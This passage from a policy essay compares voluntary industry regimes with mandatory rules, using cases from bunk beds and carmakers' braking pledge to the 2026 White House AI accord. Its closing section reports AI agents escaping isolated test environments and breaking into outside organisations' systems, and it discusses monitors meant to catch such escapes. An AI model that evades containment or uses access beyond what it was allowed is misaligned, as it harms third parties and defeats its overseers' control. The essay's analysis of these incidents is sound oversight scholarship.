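If there were 2.4 million such beds, the figure is about $175. Meeting the standard added only $15 to $40 to a bed's price, so the average net benefit was about $235 per bed.

The rule offered much less benefit for beds that already met the voluntary standard. About half of those models needed changing to meet the rule's extra requirements, which were worth $9 to $11 per changed bed and cost $5 to $10. With annual sales of 500,000, the rule would gain about $12 million from 50,000 non-complying beds and roughly $600,000 from the 225,000 complying beds that needed changing. About 95 percent of the gain would come from the non-complying beds, assuming that all their manufacturers obeyed the rule.

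The $235 gain from fixing each unsafe bed does not depend on how many other manufacturers comply. At 99 percent compliance, fixing the remaining 5,000 unsafe beds a year would still gain more than $1 million, before enforcement costs. Yet the Act would probably forbid a rule in that case if the voluntary standard was adequate. The statutory test can therefore block a rule that would pass the net-benefit calculation in the opening example.

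One reason to accept that loss is that a rule can nearly always be expected to achieve slightly higher compliance than a voluntary standard. The commission's general counsel had proposed allowing a rule whenever it was expected to do so, and the duty to rely on voluntary standards would then rarely have prevented a rule. Firms would also have had less reason to develop a good standard, since following it could not have protected them from a rule. The commission did not adopt the proposal, and it said that stronger enforcement powers could not by themselves justify replacing a voluntary standard.

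### The vote and the industry

The vote was 2–1, and CPSC (1999) published all three commissioners' statements. Thomas Moore, who voted for the rule, wrote that 90 percent compliance "could be considered substantial" for some products and that bunk beds were a close call judged only by the number of complying beds. He doubted that a rule would reach people making beds in their garages, but gave the staff the benefit of the doubt because of what was at stake.

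Mary Sheila Gall dissented. She thought compliance above 90 percent should be presumed substantial, and pointed out that fireworks had a much lower compliance rate under a mandatory rule. She saw the recalls as evidence that the commission's existing powers worked. The industry had also revised its standard several times since 1979, faster than the commission could have revised a rule, and the ASTM committee was willing to make nearly all the changes the staff now wanted. Gall asked her colleagues to give the committee time to finish, as the commission had done for baby walkers and crib slats, but they refused.

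Her point about fireworks is fair, because we should compare a voluntary standard with a law as firms would actually obey it. Her case for waiting is weaker, because the ASTM subcommittee had not yet held a formal ballot on the revisions and the commission did not know when it would. The revisions would also have done little about the firms that ignored the existing standard, and most of the benefit lay in getting those firms to comply.

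Some manufacturers wanted the rule. In the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Panel OKs Mandatory Bunk Bed Safety Standards*, a vice president of Catalina Furniture, the largest bunk-bed maker in the American West, complained that she saw non-complying beds everywhere. Her company would not have to change its designs, so it stood to gain from a law that raised its rivals' costs, like the clean firms in Denicolò's signalling model, though these rivals were saving money by leaving out protection for children. The newspaper reported that the main trade association had opposed a mandatory standard, whereas the commission's notice said the association did not oppose one.

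### Who measures compliance?

The commission relied on estimates in its bunk-bed decision, and a later report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the commission seldom had better evidence. According to GAO's *A More Active Role in Voluntary Standards Development Should Be Considered* (2012), the commission did not routinely track compliance with voluntary standards and had run no formal testing programme since 2002, citing limited resources and other work assigned by Congress. Industry representatives and consumer groups generally thought compliance was high, but they did not track it either. Product-safety experts expected lower compliance for cheap goods, products sold online, and products with many manufacturers or mainly foreign ones.

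The commission had a legal duty to devise monitoring procedures but had done little monitoring, even though its test depends on a compliance rate.

GAO also found that the law supports voluntary standards. Courts generally treat a failure to meet one as relevant evidence that a product was defective or its maker negligent, and the commission can seek a recall if the failure creates a serious hazard. Some retailers also will not stock a product without proof that it complies. High compliance under these conditions does not show what firms would do without the legal pressure.

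Some industries asked for mandatory rules, either to stop rivals from undercutting them or to replace conflicting state laws. Cigarette-lighter makers petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission for a mandatory rule in 2001, saying that many lighters, especially Chinese imports, did not meet the voluntary standard. By 2012 the commission had still not issued the general rule they wanted.

Since 2008 the commission has also been able to use a voluntary standard's success as a reason to act against firms that don't follow it. If the standard has effectively reduced a risk and firms substantially comply with it, the commission can declare that products without a particular visible safety feature are a substantial hazard. Customs officers can then stop them at the border. The commission first used this power on hand-held hair dryers without protection against electric shock and on children's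 outerwear with drawstrings. A high compliance rate can therefore prevent an ordinary safety rule and also help to justify legal action against the few firms that don't comply. The power covers only features that an inspector can easily see, so the commission can't use it against a hazard that takes laboratory testing to find.

### Bed rails and window blinds

In 2023 the commission applied the test to portable bed rails for adults, which are meant to help people get in and out of bed or avoid falling. Users can become trapped between the rail and the mattress. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Adult Portable Bed Rails* (2023) reports 284 deaths from entrapment between 2003 and 2021. More than 80 percent of the people who died in bed-rail incidents were 70 or older, according to Hoehn-Saric's *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric on Issuance of a Final Safety Standard* (2023).

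ASTM had published a voluntary standard in 2017, and the commission's staff thought it would be adequate with some changes, but none of the products they checked on the market complied. The commission wrote to 19 manufacturers in 2020 urging them to follow the standard, and a second round of testing in 2021 again found no substantial compliance (CPSC 2023). The commissioners voted 4–0 to make a modified version of the standard mandatory. The case was clearer than that of bunk beds, which had been a close call, because the tests showed that the voluntary standard had changed almost nothing.

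Window blinds raised the opposite problem, because firms complied with a standard that the commission thought too weak. The cords can strangle children. In 2018 the industry's standard eliminated accessible long cords on ready-made blinds but not on custom-made ones, which made up 44 percent of sales. The commission issued a rule for custom blinds in 2022, and the Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA) sued. WCMA's *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule* describes the voluntary standard as a success and says that the commission acknowledged substantial compliance. But the Consumer Federation of America (2023) quotes its product-safety director as saying that the voluntary process had failed children for more than two decades. Both claims can be true if the standard was too weak to protect children even when firms complied with it.

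In *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Pan, 2023), a federal appeals court struck down the rule for other reasons. It held that the commission had failed to disclose its injury reports, relied on the wrong data in its cost-benefit analysis and set an arbitrary deadline. The injury data were important because the commission had counted 209 deaths and near misses but could not tell in 123 of them whether the blind was ready-made or custom. The decision therefore gives little guidance on how good a voluntary standard must be to prevent a rule.

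The absence of a rule is poor evidence that the commission has found a voluntary standard good enough. Even when a voluntary standard fails, the Act generally allows the commission to issue a rule but doesn't require it to. In 2025 the commission withdrew a group of proposed rules, some dating back to 2009. In its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* (2025), CPSC promised to focus on hazards where mandatory standards are "truly necessary".

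### Video games

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court cited the video game industry's self-regulation as one reason to strike down a California law. The law banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The industry already rated games, using "M" for those suitable for people aged 17 and over, and encouraged shops not to sell M-rated games to younger customers without a parent's consent.

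The Federal Trade Commission sent unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 16 into shops to try to buy M-rated games. In 2000, 85 percent succeeded. In the results published in 2009, which the Court relied on, 20 percent did. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that the voluntary system already did much to help concerned parents, and that filling the "remaining modest gap" could hardly be a compelling state interest. He added that some gap was unavoidable, citing a study in which about 18 percent of retailers illegally sold alcohol to minors.

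A 20 percent failure rate was therefore acceptable for games even though 10 percent was too high for bunk beds, partly because the Court treated games as protected speech. California had to show that its law served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it, a standard few laws meet. The majority was also unpersuaded by the evidence that violent games harm children. The law would probably have failed even without the rating system, so the case gives little support for letting self-regulation defeat an ordinary safety law.

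Justice Breyer, dissenting, noted that teenagers could still buy M-rated games almost half the time at one large chain. He also warned that shops might return to their old habits now that the Court had reduced their incentive to police themselves. That didn't happen in the next couple of years. The Federal Trade Commission found that teenagers could buy M-rated games 13 percent of the time shortly before the ruling and again in 2013. But checking a customer's age is a small burden on a shop, and parents can complain if it fails to, so this is a fairly easy test of whether self-regulation lasts.

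### Printers

The European Union lets an industry agreement replace a regulation if the industry first meets certain conditions. Under the Ecodesign Directive of 2009, which covered the environmental performance of energy-related products, the European Commission was to give priority to self-regulation where it would probably meet the policy's goals faster or more cheaply than mandatory rules.

The directive listed nine criteria for judging an agreement. It had to be open to new participants, represent a large majority of the industry, and deliver more than would have happened anyway. It needed quantified targets with interim stages, a role for civil society, and monitoring with public reports. The European Commission also had to consider whether the agreement was cost-effective to administer, whether it fitted the wider goals of sustainable development, and whether market pressures, taxes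 and other laws gave firms a reason to comply. Later guidelines required agreements to cover at least 80 percent of the market.

These criteria go further than the American product-safety test. They require a promise to add something, so one that merely continues an existing trend, as the German cement industry's did, should fail. They also address durability directly, through the question about firms' incentives.

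In 2013 the European Commission accepted a voluntary agreement on imaging equipment, mainly printers and copiers, that dealt largely with energy use. By 2020 the Commission also wanted printers and cartridges to last longer and be easier to reuse, and it gave the industry six months to reach an ambitious new agreement or face regulation. The industry proposed one, but the Commission chose in its 2022 work plan to regulate instead. The old agreement no longer covered what the Commission wanted, and this mattered more than any broken promises. Manufacturers may also have had more to lose this time, because cartridges that are easy to refill threaten sales of new ones in a way that energy-saving printers don't.

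### Where the burden of proof falls

Each of these tests depends on both the content of the voluntary regime and how widely firms follow it, and none requires perfection. They differ in who bears the burden of proof. In Europe, the industry has to show that its agreement deserves to replace a regulation, while in *Brown* the burden fell on the state because it wanted to restrict speech.

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, the commission must decide that substantial compliance with a voluntary standard is likely before it can formally rely on the standard, and must find that substantial compliance is unlikely before it can reject an adequate one. If it lacks the evidence to reach either conclusion, the product stays without a mandatory rule. Weak monitoring of compliance therefore favours the industry, even though Congress never made a lack of evidence a reason not to regulate.

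The severity of harm matters a great deal in the bunk-bed decision but is not among the European criteria, perhaps because one inefficient printer does very little damage. A test designed for printers could be dangerous for a product where a single non-complying company might kill many people. At 80 percent coverage, the test would leave a fifth of the market free to ignore the agreement.

The American product-safety test also does not depend on why firms comply, so ending a rulemaking may remove the threat that kept them to the standard. The commission can start another if compliance falls, but finishing it may take a long time. A legal expert told GAO that the cigarette lighter rule took ten years from the decision to act to the final text.

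## What happened when governments codified a working voluntary regime, or left it alone?

To apply the legal tests above, a regulator has to predict what a law would add to a voluntary regime. In four well-documented cases, we can see what happened. Britain gave its takeover regulator statutory powers, and the United States followed a carmakers' pledge on automatic braking with a stricter rule. American investment banks and British newspapers stayed under voluntary arrangements, and both arrangements ended in scandal or collapse. We can't estimate how often either policy succeeds from four hand-picked cases. They probably also make voluntary regimes look worse than they are, because a collapse leads to inquiries and a quiet success doesn't.

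### The Takeover Panel

When one company bids for another, the target's shareholders need time, information and equal treatment. Since 1968 the Panel on Takeovers and Mergers, set up by the City of London's financial institutions, has written and applied the British rules for takeovers, the Takeover Code. The Panel had no statutory powers for its first 38 years. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2018), it could only censure offenders. The Stock Exchange, City trade associations and government departments decided whether to impose heavier sanctions. These sanctions did not cover everyone, did not always suit the harm done, and did not follow automatically when the Panel found a breach.

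The system still had a good reputation. The Panel could rule while a bid was under way and update the Code when bidders changed tactics. Many of the people it dealt with were bankers and lawyers who expected to bring more deals before it, so they had the same reason as diamond dealers to stay in good standing.

Parliament legislated because it had to implement a European Union directive on takeovers, which took effect in May 2006, not because the Takeover Panel had failed. The Panel's *PCP 2005/5* (2005) listed what the Panel thought essential to preserve, including its independence, control of its own procedures, and a low risk of tactical litigation, meaning lawsuits brought to delay or defeat a bid.

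Parliament largely accepted this. The Companies Act 2006 set a minimum structure, left the Panel to write the rules, and steered disputes to the Panel before the courts. It also gave the Panel power to demand information, order compensation and ask a court to enforce its rulings. Court enforcement may matter when someone doesn't depend on the City for a living, since censure may not worry them. The Panel used this power against Dave King, a businessman who had refused to obey its order to make an offer for shares in the company that owned Rangers football club.

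There is little sign that speed or flexibility suffered. Eleven years after the change, Sagayam (2017), in *Learnings from Some Recent Contested Cases Before the UK Takeover Panel*, still named flexibility, certainty and speed as the system's key features and described it as generally free of tactical litigation. But this is a takeover lawyer's professional opinion, and she did not compare the system with how it worked before 2006. Private Funds CFO, a trade magazine, reported that the Panel was busier than ever soon after the change, with 143 bids in 2006/07. This shows that the new law didn't deter bidders during a boom, but not that the Panel handled their bids as quickly as before.

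The Panel also kept changing its rules. In early 2010, the American food company Kraft won a hostile takeover of the British chocolate maker Cadbury. About 15 months later, after a long consultation, the Panel proposed giving bidders much less time to pressure a target without making a firm offer, according to IR Impact's *Takeover Panel aims to pull the plug on virtual bids* (2011). In April 2024, it proposed applying the Code to fewer companies. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys reports that the Panel confirmed the change that November, to take effect in February 2025, and cut the transition period from three years to two. The change was due to take effect ten months after it was proposed, which is quick for a legally binding rule.

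There seems to be no study of how long rulings or rule changes took before and after 2006, so a small slowdown could have gone unnoticed. The law also changed less than it might appear, because the courts had been willing to review the Panel's decisions since 1987, though they were reluctant to interfere in an ongoing bid.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In March 2016 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, announced a pledge by 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the American market. The firms promised to make the braking standard on nearly all new cars and most light trucks by September 2022. NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment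 of 20 automakers* (2016) forecast that the pledge would achieve this three years sooner than a rule could. IIHS estimated that it would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries in those three years.

All 20 firms kept the promise. By August 2020, ten had fitted the brakes to more than 95 percent of their vehicles, but five had fitted them to less than half (IIHS, *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*, 2020). Stellantis went from 43 percent to over 95 percent in a year (IIHS, *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal*, 2022). The last five firms, including General Motors and Porsche, reached 95 percent only in the final year (IIHS, *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*, 2023). The manufacturers supplied the figures, but outsiders can fairly easily check whether a car on sale has automatic brakes.

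Three consumer groups had asked NHTSA for a binding rule in January 2016, two months before the pledge. They later complained that nobody could enforce the pledge and that some of its tests were easier than those in the agency's safety-rating programme. NHTSA refused the petition in a 2017 notice, citing the rating programme and the pledge, and warned that an early standard might hold back a fast-changing technology. It added that a rule and the research behind it often take six to ten years to reach all new vehicles. Congress overrode the refusal in November 2021 by ordering a rule, which NHTSA issued in 2024.

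*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the text of the rule, gives NHTSA's reasons for it. About 90 percent of new light vehicles made in 2022 had automatic braking, but the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph, which the pledge didn't cover. In 2019, only about 1 percent of fatal rear-end crashes by cars and light trucks happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less. The pledge also required nothing for pedestrians, 6,272 of whom died in crashes that year. NHTSA was unsure whether carmakers would adopt a feature that protects people outside the car as quickly as one that protects its occupants.

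Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Fulfill Autobrake Pledge for Light-Duty Vehicles* describes the pledge's tests, and National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarises the rule's requirements.

| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | No contact at up to 62 mph, or 50 mph if the driver doesn't brake |
| Pedestrians | Nothing | Avoid them in tests in daylight and darkness |
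| Share of new vehicles | Nearly all | All |
| If a firm falls short | Bad publicity | It cannot sell the vehicle |
| Main deadline | September 2022 | September 2029 |

A car could pass the pledge's tests by slowing from 25 to 20 mph and from 12 to 7 mph, and hit the target both times. Energy of motion rises with the square of speed, so compared with slowing from 25 to 20 mph, stopping from 50 mph means removing

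50² / (25² − 20²) = 2,500 / 225 ≈ 11

times as much energy.

NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or reduce about 24,000 injuries, at an annual cost of $354 million. It put the benefits at 17 to 21 times the cost. By the agency's figures, the rule was well worth having even though nearly every firm had kept its pledge. The pledge had also made the rule cheaper, because many cars already had the sensors. NHTSA expected 95 percent of vehicles to need only new software.

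The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, got only small changes, and sued in January 2025. Its head, John Bozzella, called the agency's decision "wrong on the merits", according to Carrier Management (2025). In February, the court paused the case while the government reviewed the rule.

The case was still pending on 24 November 2026, when NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031 and asked for comments on possible technical changes. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, says the industry considers the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology and believes it would make cars brake unpredictably. The agency's head says in Land Line's *NHTSA* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". CollisionWeek's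 *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models found weaknesses at high speed and in low light, and that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. Two more years would lead to about 720 more deaths, based on the agency's 2024 estimate. That assumes that every carmaker could have met the 2029 deadline and that none will meet the standard early, so the actual figure is probably lower.

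The pledge showed that carmakers could afford the braking they had promised. It was much weaker evidence that their systems could stop a car from 62 mph or detect a pedestrian in the dark. If the technology isn't ready, NHTSA was too optimistic in 2024 about how much further the industry could go.

The forecast that the pledge would be faster than a rule looks right for the pledge's weak standard. The 2029 deadline falls nearly eight years after Congress's order, within NHTSA's range of six to ten. But the agency had also used the pledge as a reason not to start on a rule. Had it started in January 2017 and taken the same time, the deadline would have fallen in late 2024, nearly five years earlier. This calculation favors an early rule, since NHTSA says the technology matured a lot after the pledge, and a rule from 2017 might have demanded less. Still, NHTSA could have accepted the pledge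 while working on a rule, and its 2016 announcement said its regulatory work would continue.

### The investment banks

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated the brokerage businesses of American investment banks but had no clear legal authority over their parent companies. In 2004 it set up the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, which parent companies could join voluntarily. Its examiners inspected the five biggest Wall Street investment banks, which the Daily Herald lists as Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Bear Stearns. The banks had a good reason to join, because membership allowed their European operations to avoid oversight by the European Union, according to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC’s Requests For Additional Authority*.

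None of the five failed in the programme's first three years. These were mostly boom years, when even a badly supervised bank could survive, so their survival was weak evidence of good supervision.

Congress left the gap open. InvestmentNews' *Cox* (2008) reported that Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, blamed the gap on the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 when he testified to the Senate. He had repeatedly asked Congress for authority over the parent companies, but by his own account he had told it about the programme's basic flaw "in recent months", when the crisis had already begun.

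Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008 and had to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase. That September, Lehman went bankrupt, Merrill Lynch agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. SEC chairman Cox ended the CSE programme on 26 September, when it had no banks left to supervise. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said that "voluntary regulation does not work" and argued that banks' freedom to leave had weakened the programme's mandate. On this view, firms can weaken a voluntary regime without leaving it, because a supervisor may be reluctant to press a firm that can leave.

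The SEC's own inspector general put more of the blame on the agency. His report criticised its poor oversight of Bear Stearns, according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*. CBS News' *Will There be an SEC Next Year?* says the SEC repeatedly missed warning signs there. Cox replied that the main findings came down to a lack of legal authority. He had an obvious interest in saying so, because it moved the blame from his agency to Congress. Both accounts may be partly right, but more legal authority would not have helped much with problems the SEC hadn't noticed.

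Critics also blamed a change in capital rules that came with the programme. The change let the banks use their own risk models and, critics say, borrow far more. Defenders reply that several of the banks were just as heavily indebted in the late 1990s, before the programme existed. If they are right, the programme failed to stop the borrowing but didn't cause it.

Statutory supervision did not guarantee that a bank would survive either. The day before Cox's statement, regulators seized Washington Mutual, a savings bank under compulsory federal supervision, in the largest bank failure in American history. Cox's verdict therefore goes further than the evidence supports. The programme clearly did not protect the public in a crisis, but a statutory version with the same inspectors might well have missed the same risks.

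### The British press

British newspapers have regulated themselves for decades, often with a threat of legislation in the background. The Leveson Inquiry lists three Royal Commissions since the Second World War, a 1972 report on privacy and two reports by David Calcutt, a lawyer. Calcutt's first report, in 1990, gave newspapers 18 months to show that a new body, the Press Complaints Commission, could make self-regulation work. If they failed, the report recommended that Parliament create a statutory system.

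The commission handled complaints under a code written by editors, and it could not impose fines. Calcutt reviewed its work in 1993, judged it ineffective and recommended a statutory tribunal, but the government did not create one. One likely reason is fear of the press. According to The Political Quarterly, former prime ministers John Major and Tony Blair told the Leveson Inquiry that they had been afraid of antagonising it. There was also a legitimate reason to hesitate, because a government that regulates newspapers may be tempted to punish its critics.

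A probation that ends in failure without a penalty can make things worse by weakening the next threat. Suppose newspapers think there is an even chance that the government is serious. A serious government would legislate after a failed probation 80 percent of the time, and an unserious one never would. Newspapers therefore start by putting the chance of a law at 40 percent. If they fail and no law follows, the chance that the government is serious drops to

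(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6,

and the chance of a law after the next failure drops to about 13 percent. The numbers are invented, but an editor in 1993 could have reasoned in much the same way.

*The history of press inquiries* describes a cycle that the industry has repeatedly gone through. A crisis leads to an inquiry, and newspapers respond by strengthening their own scheme, though by less than the inquiry recommended. Their behaviour may improve briefly and then slip once politicians and the media lose interest. How much it improved each time is debatable, but a repeated pattern is more convincing than a single failure would be.

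In 2011 the public learned that journalists at the News of the World had hacked the phone of a murdered schoolgirl, and the government set up an inquiry under Lord Justice Leveson. His 2012 report called for a new regulator that the industry would organise but an independent board would govern. Most of the board's members would come from outside the press, no serving editor could sit on it, and a separate body would check that the regulator met set standards. Membership would be voluntary, but Parliament passed section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 to encourage newspapers to join. Under section 40, a publisher that stayed outside an approved regulator could have to pay the legal costs of someone who sued it, even if the publisher won.

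No government brought section 40 into force. In March 2018 ministers cancelled the second stage of the Leveson inquiry and said they would seek to repeal the section (Paul M, *Press regulation*, 2018). Parliament repealed it in the Media Act 2024. *Public Inquiries and UK Press Regulation* (Street, Harker and Cross) points out that Leveson's recommendations had popular and parliamentary support but that governments never fully implemented them.

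The Committee to Protect Journalists and nine other organisations made a serious argument for repeal, that publishers could have to pay even when they were in the right (CPJ, 2024). A small newspaper might avoid a true story about a rich man if even winning in court could ruin the paper. Nobody knows how often that would have happened. Inforrm (2024), a media-law blog, quotes a statement that any estimate of the financial effect would have needed too many caveats to be a robust basis for the decision.

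During the bill's passage, some peers wanted to keep an incentive to join a regulator. Press Gazette reported that Lord McNally, a former minister, accused the government of "fixing a deal" with newspaper owners, while Lord Parkinson defended the repeal as a manifesto promise that protected press freedom. Other amendments would have made ministers consult on alternative incentives before the repeal took effect. The News Media Association opposed them in its *Media Bill Report Stage Third Reading Briefing Repeal of Section 40* (2024), arguing that they would cause delay.

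The approved system now covers very little of the industry's readership. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP Annual Recognition Report* (2025) says that Impress is the only approved regulator and that every national title has stayed outside it. Many belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which the Panel says does not meet its standards for independence and effectiveness. That judgement is open to dispute, because the Panel approves regulators and so has an interest in the system, but the low coverage is not. In *Public protection from press harm virtually non-existent*, the Panel blames the failure to bring section 40 into force. That is plausible, but section 40 was never tried, and the national papers might have paid the costs, or fought the section in court, and stayed out.

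### What the laws added and what they cost

Parliament kept the takeover rules and the people who wrote them, and added legal force. The change therefore helped most when someone defied the Panel, just as the bunk-bed rule helped most where firms had ignored the voluntary standard. Hardly any carmakers were still defying their voluntary standard, and the benefit there came from making the standard tougher.

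Parliament avoided most of the usual drawbacks of a statute by leaving the Panel in charge and limiting litigation. The takeover case is good evidence that legal powers need not slow down a private regulator, but it doesn't show what would have happened if civil servants had taken over the Code. The braking rule, by contrast, brought a lawsuit, uncertainty for manufacturers and a deadline that may move. Some of these problems come from going through an agency and the courts, and some from requiring much better brakes, which would have taken years of engineering under a pledge as well.

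Whether a law would have helped with the banks and the newspapers depends on what it would have contained. A statute could have kept banks in the programme but left examiners no better at spotting risk. A press tribunal could have heard more complaints and still missed phone hacking, because victims often didn't know about it. Hacking was already a crime, and that had not been enough to prevent it.

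### How much warning there was

In both failures, some of the warning signs were visible in the design. Anyone who read the banking programme's terms in 2004 could see that a bank might leave. Calcutt's 1993 review came 18 years before the scandal that led to the Leveson Inquiry. Consumer groups also criticised the terms of the carmakers' pledge in 2016, before anyone knew whether firms would keep it. Warnings based on results came much later, if at all. Until 2007, no member of the banking programme had failed, so a legislator who judged it by that measure would have seen no problem.

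A legislature can safely wait for signs of failure only if it has time to make a law between those signs and serious harm. Bear Stearns collapsed within about a week, and six months later the programme had no members. The braking rule took two and a half years from Congress's order to the final text, and its deadline was more than five years after that. At that pace, a rule for investment banks ordered the day after the Bear Stearns sale would have come far too late. With the press, governments had plenty of time and chose not to use it.

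A legislature can shorten the delay by passing powers in advance and holding them in reserve. Section 40 was one such power, but it went unused for eleven years. After 2018, newspapers knew the government wanted to repeal it, so they had little reason to join an approved regulator to avoid it.

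## How well has the voluntary regime for frontier AI worked so far?

Developers of frontier AI have made many promises since 2023, but few are as easy to check as the carmakers' pledge on automatic braking, which specified test speeds and a deadline. By December 2026 the American regime consisted of public pledges, companies' own safety policies, testing agreements with the government and an accord signed at the White House that September. Its short record includes several incidents in which developers' AI systems broke into other organisations' computers.

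### From the 2023 commitments to the Accord

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to safeguards meant to make AI products safe before release. Some of these commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (Fortune, 2023). Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024). In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and promised to pursue bipartisan legislation.

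At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers also promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they apply. The US government then began to test models itself. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first agreements for this testing, with Anthropic and OpenAI. *AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), reports that the AI Safety Institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements in 2026 to test developers' models before deployment.

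In May 2026 President Trump was about to sign an executive order that would have built on these agreements. Under a leaked draft, a developer could ask the government whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give agencies and trusted partners early access to find and fix security weaknesses before the public release. The draft explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. The White House still called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some invited executives were already on their way.

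Trump signed an order in June setting up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials have kept the detailed rules private. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) says they reportedly include a 30-day review, during which the government would hold models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of access. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein had discussed a 90-day window, so the burden on developers seems much lighter than it might have been.

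The latest addition is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to the text in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company promises four layers of control:

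- Internal controls to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. (Alignment means, roughly, that a model does what its developers intend.) The controls must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
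- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and to ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty.

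### Controls that work as intended

The Accord does not set a required level of safety. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate as the company intends. Suppose a developer builds a monitor that it expects to catch half of a model's attempts to leave its test environment. If the monitor catches half, an honest auditor could report that it is operating as intended. The chemical industry's certification scheme had the same weakness.

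The Accord also doesn't name a level of risk at which a company must stop training a model or hold back its release. There is a reasonable case for leaving this out at first, because the technology changes quickly and the companies have promised to write standards together. But until they do, nobody can say how much risk a fully compliant company would still create.

The hacking clause comes closest to a safety standard because it describes an outcome. Three of the six signatories had failed to achieve that outcome in the months before they signed.

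In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of a group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves). The agents escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

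On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The announcement came at least three months after the earliest breach. That delay alone doesn't show whether Anthropic held back the news or was slow to notice the breaches. Either would be a problem, but slowness to notice would also mean that its monitoring had failed.

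Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic later reported a fourth case and that Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own. OpenAI's models also hacked an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

These incidents count against the arrangements that preceded the Accord, under which the same companies had published safety frameworks and let the government test some of their models. They don't show that the Accord has failed, because they happened before it. The companies deserve some credit for disclosing what happened, since a regime in which developers hid such incidents would be worse, even though it would appear to work better.

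According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, another internal team would add little unless executives had to listen to it. The board committee could help by hearing warnings from safety staff that executives had ignored, but only if directors are willing to delay a product that the chief executive wants to release.

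### Six signatories

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a post that the leaders of "every major American lab" had made the commitment (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). That is roughly right if "major" labs are the companies best known for building frontier models. But Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos were among those who attended the meeting and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the 2023 commitments. Sixteen companies eventually joined those commitments, but only six have signed the Accord.

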